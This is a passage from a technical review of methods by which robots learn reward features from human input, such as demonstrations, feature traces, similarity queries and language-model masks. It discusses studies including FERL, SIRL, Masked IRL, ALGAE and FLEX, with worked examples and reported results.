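The scenes were another limit, because the other car followed the same path in every comparison. A preference for staying to its left would therefore be hard to distinguish from a preference for driving in the left lane. The test comparisons used the same path and showed routes optimised for random weights on the hand-written features. Better accuracy on them is good evidence that the learned feature helps predict these drivers' choices in this scene, but not that it describes what they care about.

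### Selecting from a long candidate list

In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) generate candidate features mechanically, using all the numbers in the state, their squares and their pairwise products. A state of d numbers gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, which is 14 for d = 4 and 495 for d = 30. A robot that matches the expert's average on every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states.

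To choose among the candidates without knowing the reward, they use the Boltzmann model in reverse. If people choose high-reward trajectories more often, the log probability of a trajectory should rise with its reward. They estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations and add up the logarithms along each trajectory:

log P(ξ) = log P(s₁) + log P(s₂) + …

They then rank the candidates by how strongly each one's total correlates with this figure, keep the highest-ranked, and learn weights for those. The table gives the true reward the resulting policies earned on three standard control tasks.

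| Task | All candidates | Hand-picked | Selected | Benchmark with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −220.8 | −214.1 | −216.8 | −157.0 |
| CartPole | 114.7 | 92.9 | 454.9 | 500.0 |
| Acrobot | −132.3 | −500.0 | −134.6 | −73.5 |

CartPole was the only task where selecting features gave a large improvement over using every candidate. On the other two tasks the scores were similar, although selection brought the states the robot visited closer to the expert's. Hand-picked features failed on two of the three tasks even after repeated attempts, which suggests how hard it is to write a list by hand. In a follow-up paper, the method used 10 to 20 weights on four harder simulated robots. It beat AIRL on all four but fell short of the expert on three.

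All the experts in both papers were trained policies, so nobody knows how well the feature selection would work on human demonstrations. Frequency is also an imperfect stand-in for reward, because if every demonstration starts at the same shelf, states near it are common whether or not the person likes the shelf.

In the laptop example, let x be the cup's sideways position and l the laptop's. The squared distance between them is x² − 2xl + l², so the candidate list contains everything needed to express it. But if the laptop never moves, l is a constant and xl is a multiple of x. Then x and xl correlate equally with any label, so the ranking can't separate a feature that involves the laptop from one that involves only the table.

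### How much data a richer list needs

Some methods compromise between a short list of features, which needs little data, and raw measurements, which need a lot. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to actively chosen comparisons. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features, but Katz and colleagues point out that the features were still designed by hand.

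In a combined feature like Choi and Kim's, each component can appear, appear negated or be left out, so M components allow up to 3ᴹ combinations. Their highway test had 31 components, which allows up to about 600 trillion combinations. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, and log₂(3³¹) is about 49, so identifying one combination takes at least 50 comparisons. This estimate is rough, and the true figure is lower because many combinations are contradictory or redundant.

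Fifty answers is few for so large a space, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of combinations. A long list of features may therefore still be workable. But the calculation assumes that every answer rules out half the remaining candidates, and the three demonstrations on the table ruled out none.

### Why accuracy in similar scenes can't settle it

Testing each candidate reward on new choices does not always show a designer which features are right. The spinning arm's reward passed such a test, and in the cup example, all three rewards predict 88% of new choices correctly as long as the laptop stays at the right-hand edge.

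Adding a few different scenes barely helps if the designer looks only at average accuracy. Suppose the laptop is on the left edge in 2% of test scenes, with the routes from the top row of the earlier table. The laptop reward predicts 88% of those choices correctly and the left-side reward only 12%, but their overall accuracies differ by 0.02 × (0.88 − 0.12), or 1.5 percentage points. The designer could dismiss such a small gap as noise, but a robot using the left-side reward would carry coffee over the laptop whenever someone moved it to the left.

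Levine, Popović and Koltun measured this kind of failure in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). Their method, GPIRL, learns a weight for each feature that controls how much that feature can affect the reward, so the weights of irrelevant features drop towards zero. In their highway experiment, the expert drove as fast as possible but slowed near police vehicles. They tested each learned reward on the highway where it was learned and on four new random highways.

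With discrete features, GPIRL did only modestly better than earlier methods on the training highway, but much better on new highways. Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward but had not expressed it in the correct features. They also acknowledge that they chose tasks that were hard for linear rewards, and that earlier methods should do about as well as GPIRL when given good features.

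### Choosing scenes that separate the candidates

The case for learning features from behaviour is strongest when the robot can choose what to ask. A useful question is one where the candidates make confident predictions that disagree. Information gain measures this as

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate)

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. For another scene like the original three demonstrations, the gain is zero, because the answer is equally predictable under every candidate. For each of the three new scenes in the table, it is 0.32 bits. A robot that looked for the highest gain would therefore ask to see the laptop moved without anyone having to tell it to.

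In practice, the most informative question can be a strange one. Katz and colleagues show an example in which the driver must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. They instead chose two weight vectors, w and w′, that maximise

p(w) p(w′) + μ ‖w − w′‖

where p is the current (unnormalised) posterior and μ sets how much difference between the vectors counts. They then showed the best trajectory for each. This produces realistic choices between plausible drivers, but it looks for disagreement only among weights on the listed features. Katz and colleagues learned the extra feature afterwards, so none of the questions could target it, and they suggest alternating the two steps in future.

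People can also create an informative scene themselves. In Ngui and colleagues' method, a person moves an object while the robot's planned motion stays fixed. If they push the laptop away from the cup's path, the cup's height and position over the table don't change, so neither can explain the edit. This narrows the cause to the laptop but doesn't establish which of its properties matters. The person could want more distance between the cup and the laptop, or want the space under the cup kept clear.

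Pre-training can narrow the set of candidate features before the person gives any input. If a robot has already learned many household tasks, it can start with the features that were useful in those tasks and use the person's answers to learn the weights. How well this works depends on how much the new task overlaps with the earlier ones. A robot whose earlier tasks never involved liquids is unlikely to have learned a feature for how full a cup is.

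Recent methods mostly add another source of information instead of trying to infer the features from motion alone. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses language to specify features and demonstrations to set their weights. *Masked IRL* (2025) learns from demonstrations with language labels, partly to avoid spurious correlations, and also uses the demonstrations to interpret ambiguous instructions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use targeted comparisons but still assume that the robot already has a set of candidate features.

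## Learning features from human input designed for the purpose

Demonstrations and comparisons show a robot what a person wants overall, so the robot has to work out both the features and their weights from the same data. In their 2023 review, Bobu and colleagues argue that matching a person's features should be an explicit goal alongside learning the task. Several methods do this with input from people about the features themselves. A person can name a feature, guide the robot so that one feature changes, or say which motions are alike.

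### Naming the feature behind a choice

The simplest addition to a comparison is to ask for the reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, the person picks one of two trajectories and then says which feature was most responsible for the choice. The robot treats this second answer as evidence about the weights too:

P(f | θ) = exp(β θ_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β θ_i |ΔΦ_i|)

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories on feature f, and the sum runs over every feature on the robot's list. This β describes how reliably people name the right feature, and it can differ from the β for comparisons.

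A feature query can resolve cases that ordinary comparisons can't. In the earlier example of an apple right beside the laptop, a weight of 2 on either object's distance predicted every choice equally well, so even a thousand answers left the probability of each hypothesis at 0.50. With β = 1, the person would answer a feature query with "laptop" with probability 0.88 under the laptop hypothesis and 0.12 under the apple hypothesis, so one such answer raises the posterior probability of the laptop hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.88.

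As printed, the formula takes the absolute value of the feature difference but not of the weight. If someone dislikes height strongly enough to give it a weight of −2, the formula makes height the least likely answer, even when it was the whole reason for the choice. The formula works only if the designer defines each feature so that people want more of it. Taking the absolute value of the whole product, as the paper does when it estimates β, would remove this restriction.

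To choose its questions, the robot looks for the one expected to remove the most "volume", meaning probability, from the wrong hypotheses. With p(a) as the robot's overall prediction for answer a, the paper's criterion simplifies to

expected volume removed = 1 − Σ p(a)²

This score is highest when the robot can't predict the answer, whatever the reason. With seven features there are 14 possible answers. A question about two identical trajectories would make all 14 equally likely and get the maximum score, 0.93, although the answer would be useless. The information gain criterion from the cup example would score that question zero. The researchers drew their questions from a fixed pool of 7,000, in which each trajectory was the best one for some plausible reward, and this probably excluded the worst cases.

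The weakness may help explain one of their odder results. In simulation, letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question improved learning. For one true reward, the probability on weights close to the truth rose from 0.6 to at least 0.8 after 40 questions. When the robot also accounted for possible skipped answers when choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. The researchers suspect that the volume criterion interacts badly with this more realistic model of the person.

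The researchers then tested feature queries on ten students with driving experience. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a feature query, and the researchers learned one reward from each set. In ten new traffic scenes, the students preferred the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time, and they rated the queries as useful (5.8 out of 7). Both methods used 20 questions, but each feature query required two answers instead of one.

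A person can answer a feature query correctly only if the right feature is on the robot's list and they understand what the listed features mean. If the robot measures only laptop distance and height, someone protecting their body from the coffee must name the wrong feature or skip the question. In the paper's model, a skip indicates that all the features contributed about equally, which would be false here. Free-text reasons, like those Hwang and colleagues used in 2026, don't have to match a list, but the robot's inputs must still contain whatever the reasons refer to.

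### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) introduces FERL, a method that lets people add a feature the robot lacks. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) extends FERL to robots that start with no features. In the original version, when a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates its situational confidence. If confidence is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), the robot stops and asks for feature traces.

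A feature trace is a motion that a person guides the robot through, along which the value of the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. Traces therefore include states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as holding the cup right over the keyboard.

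The method assumes that the feature's value never rises along a trace (monotonicity) and that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. A person who can't start or finish at an extreme can give a percentage instead, for example to indicate that a trace starts at half the maximum.

A neural network φ learns the feature from pairs of states. For any two states, the model gives the probability that the first has the higher value:

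P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training then minimises

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers every pair of states from the same trace, with the earlier state as s, and is small when the network gives earlier states higher values. The second sum covers pairs of starting states and pairs of end states from different traces. Each of its terms is smallest when both probabilities are one half, so minimizing the sum trains the network to give all starting states the same value and all end states the same value.

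This turns a few motions into a lot of training data. Ten traces of 31 states each, the average length in the later experiments, give 4,650 ordered pairs, but these come from only ten human movements and are far from independent. The same traces give only 90 endpoint pairs. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing the endpoint pairs, Bobu and colleagues set λ to 10 and included each endpoint pair five extra times.

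The loss uses the order of the states but not how much the feature changes between them. One person may mind the arm only within five centimetres of a laptop, while another minds every centimetre closer equally. If they guide the arm along the same traces, the robot learns the same feature from both. A weighted sum can scale that feature but can't change its shape, so a taught feature can have the wrong shape, just as a badly written formula can.

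Once the network is trained, the robot rescales the network's output and adds it to the feature list with a weight of zero. It then reuses the push that it could not explain to update the new feature's weight and plans a new trajectory, so the person doesn't have to repeat the correction.

### What an expert could teach

Bobu and colleagues first collected traces on a real seven-joint arm from an expert who knew how the algorithm worked. The expert taught six features: height above the table, the cup's tilt, closeness to a laptop, the same laptop feature tested with the laptop in a new place, closeness to a person (with a wider zone in front of them than at their sides), and a penalty for passing over or between two objects.

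The evaluation compared each learned feature with the true formula at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The error measure was the mean squared error divided by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means that teaching brought no improvement. With more traces, errors fell (p < .0001) and depended less on which traces the robot received (p = .0072). Four traces were enough for the table feature and for the laptop feature when the laptop stayed where it had been in training. The two-object feature needed more, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

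Irrelevant inputs were a problem here too. The available inputs were 27 position coordinates and nine numbers for the gripper's orientation, but training the network on all 36 produced spurious correlations. For the main results, the researchers therefore gave it only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. An automatic test chose the right group about 85% of the time, and a wrong choice made the learned feature worse. For the two-object feature, cutting the input to the nine coordinates of the gripper and the objects let the network learn the fine detail it had missed. FERL removes the need to write a formula for the feature, but these results still depended on someone knowing which measurements the formula would use.

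The next experiments tested whether a taught feature leads to a better reward. In three tasks, the robot already had a relevant feature and an irrelevant one (the cup's tilt), but lacked a second relevant one. The baseline was deep maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from demonstrations, and it was also given the known features. With up to ten traces for FERL and up to ten demonstrations for the baseline, FERL's reward was closer to the true reward at every amount of data (p < .0001). FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while the baseline's showed no such trend with more demonstrations. The researchers also used the learned rewards to plan trajectories between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and FERL's trajectories scored better on the true reward (p = .0001).

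In the version that starts from an empty list, the expert taught one, two or three features separately and then gave one demonstration per feature to set the weights. FERL's reward was again closer to the truth overall (p < .0001). Its trajectories were better than the baseline's in the tasks with two or three features (p = .0097 for those two tasks together), but equally good when only table height mattered.

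### What novices could teach

Twelve people who were new to the method then taught the table, laptop and person features, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they did this online by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features had much lower errors than untrained networks (p < .0001). The errors were not significantly different from those of features an expert taught in the same simulator (p = .0964), but Bobu and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the two were equally good.

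Participants said it was easy to think of suitable traces, although several found the mouse frustrating. Nearly all were young men, and all had a technical background. They had considerable help, including a video, a manual, a practice round with feedback, and an explanation and picture of each feature. The study therefore tested whether people can teach a feature that someone has described to them, but not whether they can recognise for themselves what the robot is missing.

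The researchers learned rewards from these features and compared the results with the same baseline. This table summarises how close the learned rewards came to the true reward.

| Features taught | Teacher | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | FERL better (p < .0001) |
| One missing feature | Novices, simulated arm | FERL better (p < .0001) |
| Every feature | Expert, real arm | FERL better (p < .0001) |
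| Every feature | Novices, simulated arm | No significant difference |

The baseline always learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, which gave it an advantage in the comparisons with novices. But an expert also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set FERL's weights in the novice conditions, so no condition relied on novices alone.

Part of the difference between the second and fourth rows may come simply from how many features are taught. Suppose two features matter equally and vary independently, and the errors in each taught feature have 20% of that feature's variance. If the robot has an exact formula for one feature and a person teaches the other, the errors make up 10% of the reward's variance. If people teach both, the errors make up 20%.

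### Judging which motions are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into features to teach one at a time. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead ask people which two of three trajectories are most similar, which sounds easier. Suppose motions A and B pass on opposite sides of the table but both stay low and far from the laptop. Motion C follows almost the same path as A but crosses the laptop. Someone who picks A and B as the most similar has indicated that the laptop matters and the side of the table doesn't, without naming either.

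A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and d is the squared distance between two such lists. If the person picks P₁ and P₂ and leaves out N, the loss is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

Training pulls the chosen pair, P₁ and P₂, together until each is closer to the other than to N by at least the margin α. If α = 1, d(P₁, P₂) = 1, d(P₁, N) = 3 and d(P₂, N) = 1.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5, so training would keep adjusting the distances until P₂ was closer to P₁ than to N by at least 1. The robot then learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, using the network's output as its features.

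A simulated person with four true features answered 100 to 1,000 of these similarity queries. The tests used a small grid world and a robot arm whose trajectories each consisted of 2,037 numbers. The researchers measured how well a linear formula could recover the true features from the network's output, and how well the robot then learned 20 different rewards. With 1,000 queries, SIRL did better on both measures than networks trained on the same number of preference comparisons and networks trained to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input. With only 100 queries on the arm, it had no advantage.

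An untrained random network often did better than one trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained network had learned features that correlated with the reward in the training data but didn't cause it, a bias the untrained network didn't have.

In the SIRL user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity queries about a simulated arm, and the researchers pooled all 1,000 answers. Only the arm's distances from the table and the laptop mattered. The network trained on these answers was twice as predictive of the two distances as a random network (p < .0001). It also led to better predictions of people's preferences (p = .0246), even when the researchers left out the person's own similarity answers (p = .0427). The effect was much smaller than in the simulations. The study compared SIRL only with a random network, so it doesn't show whether real people's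 similarity answers are more useful than the same number of preference answers.

Learned distances of this kind could also replace the hand-written similarity measure in LESS, the choice model that discounts near-duplicate trajectories, though the SIRL study used them only to learn rewards.

### Learning what matters in an image

Many newer robots work from camera images and may lack even the raw measurements of object positions that FERL relies on. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapt the idea to video with a method called RAPL. They define a robot's image encoding as aligned with a person's representation when, for any three videos, both agree on which of two is closer to the third. Researchers can't observe a person's representation directly or check every triplet, so RAPL learns from a sample of rankings.

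A person ranks three videos i, j and k from best to worst, and the method takes this to mean that j is more similar to i than k is. It models the probability of that as

P = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of another so that the total distance between matched encodings is as small as possible. The robot adjusts the encoding to make the rankings probable, then rewards itself for producing frames whose encodings closely match those of a video of preferred behaviour. It uses the rankings only to learn the encoding, not to fit a separate reward network.

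However, ranking by preference differs somewhat from judging similarity. Suppose video i is perfect, j passes 2 units too close to the laptop at a penalty of 1 per unit, and k is 1 unit too high at a penalty of 3 per unit. The person ranks them i, j, k, because their total penalties are 0, 2 and 3. In unweighted feature distance, though, k is closer to i than j is. To fit the ranking, the encoding has to stretch differences in height relative to differences in laptop distance. It therefore includes some of this person's trade-offs, which is useful for serving them but may make it less suitable for someone else. SIRL uses similarity judgements so that different people and tasks can share the result.

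Tian and colleagues tested RAPL with a simulated person who ranked 150 triplets according to a known reward. In one task, the robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. The robot did as well when trained on the learned reward as on the true one. In a second task, which required pushing two objects together, RAPL's reward did better than two other learned rewards. One of these used the same 150 rankings to predict reward directly, and the other used 500 demonstrations to learn how far the task had progressed. Both gave high rewards to some behaviour that the simulated person disliked. RAPL's human input also included ten expert demonstrations, which it used as examples of good behaviour.

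Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used real robots and real people's rankings. In one of three tasks, a robot that had learned from many operators to pick up bags of chips often squeezed them in the middle, but the user wanted it to hold the edges. The method learned an encoding from 20 human rankings, used the resulting reward to generate many more rankings automatically, and adjusted the robot's behaviour with them. The researchers report that this cut the human preference data they needed to a fifth. The saving depends on the first 20 rankings, because any mistake in the encoding will carry over into the automatic ones.

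Merker et al. (2026) and Ngui et al. (2026) also ask people for targeted input, but unlike FERL, neither method has people teach a new feature from scratch.

### Is this input cheaper?

The methods ask for different skills and need different things in advance. The amounts in this table come from the studies above.

| Input | What the person does | Amount | What the robot needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
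| Feature query | Names the feature behind a choice | 20 per person | A complete list of understandable features |
| Feature trace | Guides the arm so that one feature falls | 10 per feature | Measurements that the feature depends on |
| Similarity query | Picks the two most similar of three motions | 100 per person, 1,000 in total | Measurements of the whole scene |
| Ranked videos | Ranks videos by preference | 150 simulated or 20 real | A pretrained image network and examples of good behaviour |

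Feature queries are probably the least work, since the person has already compared the trajectories. They also provide the least new information, because the designer wrote the features beforehand.

Traces taught the robot more per recorded state than demonstrations did, but the results don't show that they save people effort. With three features to teach from scratch, FERL used 30 traces and three demonstrations, and the baseline used 30 demonstrations. A trace had 31 recorded states on average and a demonstration had 64, so FERL used about 1,120 states and the baseline 1,920. But the teacher made 33 separate movements for FERL and 30 for the baseline. Bobu and colleagues don't report how long teaching took with either method, or compare how tiring the two were.

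Collecting a thousand similarity answers to learn two distances isn't worth the effort if a designer could write both formulas in a few minutes. Each participant also answered another 100 comparisons about their preferences, 70 of which the researchers used to train the reward. The argument for the method is that the effort can be shared, since a new user can benefit from similarity answers that other people gave. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that learning a good representation may take hundreds of queries, and suggest choosing more informative ones.

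Even a quick judgement can take a long time to collect with real robots. Tian and colleagues report that gathering 200 preference rankings for one task took about a day. Reducing 200 rankings to 20 therefore matters more for robots than for language models, which can produce two answers to compare in seconds.

No study compares all four kinds of input on the same task with the same people, so there is no general ranking by how much effort they require from people. The evidence best supports asking for traces when the robot has most of the right features and lacks one that the person can point to. Similarity queries make more sense when many people will use the same robot for different purposes.

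### When the taught feature is wrong

A noisy feature can harm planning even when its average error is small. If the learned laptop feature should be 1 everywhere above the laptop but is 0.2 in a small patch covering 1% of the test states, the patch adds only 0.0064 to the mean squared error. But a planner that penalizes high values of the feature will tend to send the cup through that patch as it crosses the table. Comparisons of planned trajectories would be more likely than the error scores to reveal this problem, but Bobu and colleagues report those comparisons only for features taught by experts.

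They suggest that the robot could decide whether to keep a new feature by checking whether situational confidence improves, or by showing the person the feature or the resulting behaviour and asking for approval. The confidence check is weak if the robot uses only the push that prompted the request, because even a poor feature could raise confidence. A new correction in a different scene would be a better test.

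The robot can also entangle features, learning two as if they were one. If every trace that moves away from the laptop also moves down towards the table, closeness to the laptop and height fall together, and the network can fit the traces using either. The teacher can prevent this by starting at different heights and keeping some traces level, but must first realise that height might be confused with distance. The laptop must also move between traces, or the network could learn closeness to a spot on the table instead. The expert moved the laptop when teaching the feature that was tested with it in a new place, and collected up to 40 traces instead of 20.

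When SIRL was tested with real people, predictions were slightly better for the six participants whose preferences involved both table and laptop distance, which suggests that the network had partly merged the two features. Similarity queries make such merging hard to avoid. When one motion differs in height and another in laptop distance, the person must decide which difference is larger, and some participants struggled with this. Their answers may then depend on which feature they care about more, so the learned features would be less independent of preferences than the method intends. The camera angle also changed some people's judgements.

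Some features are hard to teach with traces. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example, because a person may know that a motion is uncomfortable without knowing how to make the discomfort fall steadily. Constraints are also awkward to trace. For example, the hand-written input that helped so much in the Itch Scratching task records whether the robot has just made a valid scratch. It is either true or false, so there is no gradual change for a person to trace. For the two-object feature, the expert had to label some traces with intermediate values, because not every useful path ran from the highest value to the lowest.

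FERL cannot learn features that depend on information missing from the network's input. It learns a function of the current state, which in these experiments contained positions and orientations but no speeds. If a person wanted the arm to slow down near a laptop, the network could not learn this even from perfect guidance, because none of its inputs would distinguish fast from slow.

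## Using language models to choose the features

Teaching a robot its features takes effort, and much of what people would teach it is common knowledge. For example, most people would guess that someone carrying coffee cares more about a laptop than about an apple. A language model trained on large amounts of text can make the same guess before the person demonstrates anything. This guess serves as a Bayesian prior over which features are relevant.

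This prior matters most when behaviour can't show which object the person cares about, as when the apple is right beside the laptop. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.95 on the laptop, a thousand answers would have left it at 0.95. That prior is reasonable for most people, but misleading if the apple is a fragile glass ornament. Once someone moves the ornament across the table, each comparison between the two objects multiplies the odds in its favour by 7.4, so its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.28 after one answer and 0.74 after two. If the language model had removed the apple from the list, its probability would stay at zero whatever the answers.

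### One instruction, step by step

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to "keep the coffee away from my laptop" and guides it through a few demonstrations. *Masked IRL* starts with a list of candidate features, which in its experiments are 19 raw measurements: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

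The language model GPT-4o then receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and returns a mask, which is a string with a 1 or a 0 for each measurement. An ideal mask keeps the six measurements of the gripper's and laptop's positions and marks the other 13 as irrelevant. The robot can use the mask to hide the irrelevant measurements or to make the reward depend less on them.

Finally, the robot uses the Boltzmann model to fit a neural network reward to the demonstrations. It still needs the demonstrations because the instruction doesn't specify how far it must stay from the laptop or how long a detour is acceptable.

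This way of selecting inputs began with imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrated actions without learning a reward. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 a yes-or-no question about each of 29 object types and about 80 colours and textures. They then blanked out everything in the camera image except the relevant objects. Across 13 simulated tasks, robots trained on the reduced images needed fewer demonstrations than those trained on the originals. Eighteen people also wrote the lists by hand. This took them significantly longer than using the language model (p < .001) and gave similar results.

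### Deleting an input or training the reward to ignore it

To delete an input, the robot sets it to zero everywhere. *Masked IRL* instead adds random noise to each supposedly irrelevant input and penalises any change in the reward:

masking loss = Σ |r(state with noise in input j) − r(state)|

total loss = demonstration loss + λ · masking loss

The sum runs over the inputs marked as irrelevant, and λ sets how strongly the robot follows the mask. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1.

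If the reward is a weighted sum of the inputs, noise of size ε in input j changes the reward by ε|θⱼ|, which averages ½|θⱼ|. The masking loss is then an ℓ₁ penalty on only the inputs that the language model marks as irrelevant. When the apple is beside the laptop, this penalty can break the tie between weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which the ordinary ℓ₁ penalty could not. If the language model marks apple distance as irrelevant, the average masking losses per state are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the robot chooses (2, 0), which protects the laptop.

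The penalty also allows demonstrations to correct a wrong mask. If the mask marks the apple as irrelevant when it matters, demonstrations that clearly avoid the apple can outweigh the penalty. Deleting the apple from the input would make this correction impossible.

The researchers tested both approaches on a simulated arm carrying a mug. There were five features, such as distance to the laptop, and each simulated person wanted more of a feature, wanted less of it or ignored it. Excluding the case where a person ignores all five, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The baseline was a reward network that received the instruction but no mask. To perform as well as the masking loss, deletion needed up to 33% more demonstrations, and the baseline needed 4.7 times as many on average.

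Both approaches beat the baseline when the masks were correct. With GPT-4o's masks, the masking loss still beat the baseline, but deletion performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. This fits the explanation above, since extra demonstrations can't restore a deleted input.

For a test on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by choosing a trajectory with its learned reward. With correct masks, the masking loss reduced regret on new preferences by 59.4% relative to the baseline. With GPT-4o's masks, the reduction was 44.8%, so errors in those masks eliminated roughly a quarter of the improvement. However, the robot only chose among existing trajectories, which gave it little opportunity to exploit faults in its learned reward. The masking loss tests changes of at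 most one unit, so a network could still respond to an irrelevant input far outside that range, as it did to the velocity of the spinning arm.

### Finding a feature that is missing

A mask can only select features that are already on the list, so if the list has no feature for laptop distance, the language model has to propose one. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, ALGAE, which compares what the person did with what the robot would have done.

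Suppose the robot's plan under its current reward carries the coffee straight over the laptop, while the person's demonstration goes around it. GPT-4o receives both trajectories and names one feature that could explain the difference. It then writes code to compute that feature, and the robot refits all the weights to the demonstrations. If the new plan still differs from the demonstration, the process repeats.

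The table shows results for two tasks with a simulated arm, in which the missing feature was distance to the laptop or to a person. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory and 0 means the worst. The tests changed either the goal or the position of the laptop or person.

| Method | Laptop, new goal | Laptop moved | Person, new goal | Person moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
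| Language model lists all features at once | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Language model also sets the weights | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from all raw measurements | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

For the laptop, the comparison with a demonstration made a large difference. Without it, the language model tended to list many irrelevant features. For the person, ALGAE was no better than letting the language model write the whole reward, although Peng and colleagues describe ALGAE as better across all features.

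On Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, ALGAE used three human demonstrations for each of three household tasks. It did better than a reward written entirely by the language model, and the gap was larger than in simulation. In the cluttered room, the language model had included the robot's position relative to every object.

In the simulations, ALGAE compared trajectories on the true features to determine when to stop, but a robot in a home doesn't have access to those features. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge whether the behaviour is right instead. Without a reliable stopping rule, the robot may stop while a feature is still missing or keep adding irrelevant ones.

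### Adding, generalising and removing features

ALGAE never removes a feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduces FLEX, which adds features but also generalises and removes them, based on what the person says about the robot's behaviour. Suppose the robot has a feature for distance to a bowl, and the person says "keep the coffee away from my laptop". GPT-4o first checks whether the existing features cover this request and, if not, adds laptop distance. It then infers the intent behind the request and may widen the feature to distance from all electronic devices. Last, it checks each feature separately and removes bowl distance if it seems irrelevant. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations.

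The researchers first tested FLEX on small grid worlds, where each scenario needed a different combination of edits. In one, a robot had to avoid hot appliances while ignoring a fridge. The scores use the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Method | Add only | Generalise only | Remove only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long list, then remove features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
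| One request for a complete new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The third method lists everything and hides what seems irrelevant. It works well when only removal is needed. It does worse when the person mentions a stove but means anything hot, because a list of separate objects doesn't contain the broader category. The method in the last row uses the same language model as FLEX but without separate steps, so part of FLEX's advantage comes from asking the model narrower questions.

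In a longer simulation, a robot arm received five successive corrections while the objects around it changed. The coffee version begins with a mistaken request to go near a bowl, which adds an irrelevant feature. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well through the rest. The other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections for a simulated arm, five for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = .035) and for understanding their intent (p = .006). The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. But the researchers had assigned participants the preference to teach, and showed them the ideal trajectory beside the robot's.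 The study therefore shows that FLEX can interpret people's wording, but not that people can work out for themselves which feature is missing.

### How often the selection is wrong

When the researchers ran FLEX's three operations separately, adding failed in 8.6% of 105 trials, generalising in 5.7% and removing in 3.8%. A failure could be an unnecessary edit, a missing edit or the wrong feature. If failures were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one. The full method still scored 0.91 or more in every scenario, probably because a later step can remove a feature added by mistake and learning from the demonstrations can give it a small weight. The 105 trials repeat only seven scenarios with very short feature lists, so error rates could be higher in a cluttered kitchen.

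The errors in *Masked IRL* were mostly of the less harmful kind, keeping irrelevant inputs. With clear instructions about a single feature, GPT-4o kept every relevant input, but 21% of the inputs it kept were irrelevant. It may not have kept every relevant input when instructions covered several features, and the experiment in which deletion performed poorly included such instructions.

Peng and colleagues printed GPT-4's answers in full for the imitation tasks, so readers can check them. For "a vowel with multiple colors", the researchers' own list had 62 suitable colours and textures. GPT-4 found 56 and wrongly added three, including plain yellow. For "a consonant with a warm color", it accepted a dark red and green stripe but rejected a red and green one. Separate yes-or-no questions can easily produce this inconsistency, because the model answers each one without access to the others.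 The researchers' list also mistakenly left out the consonant T, which GPT-4 included, so an error rate measured against a human list includes some human errors.

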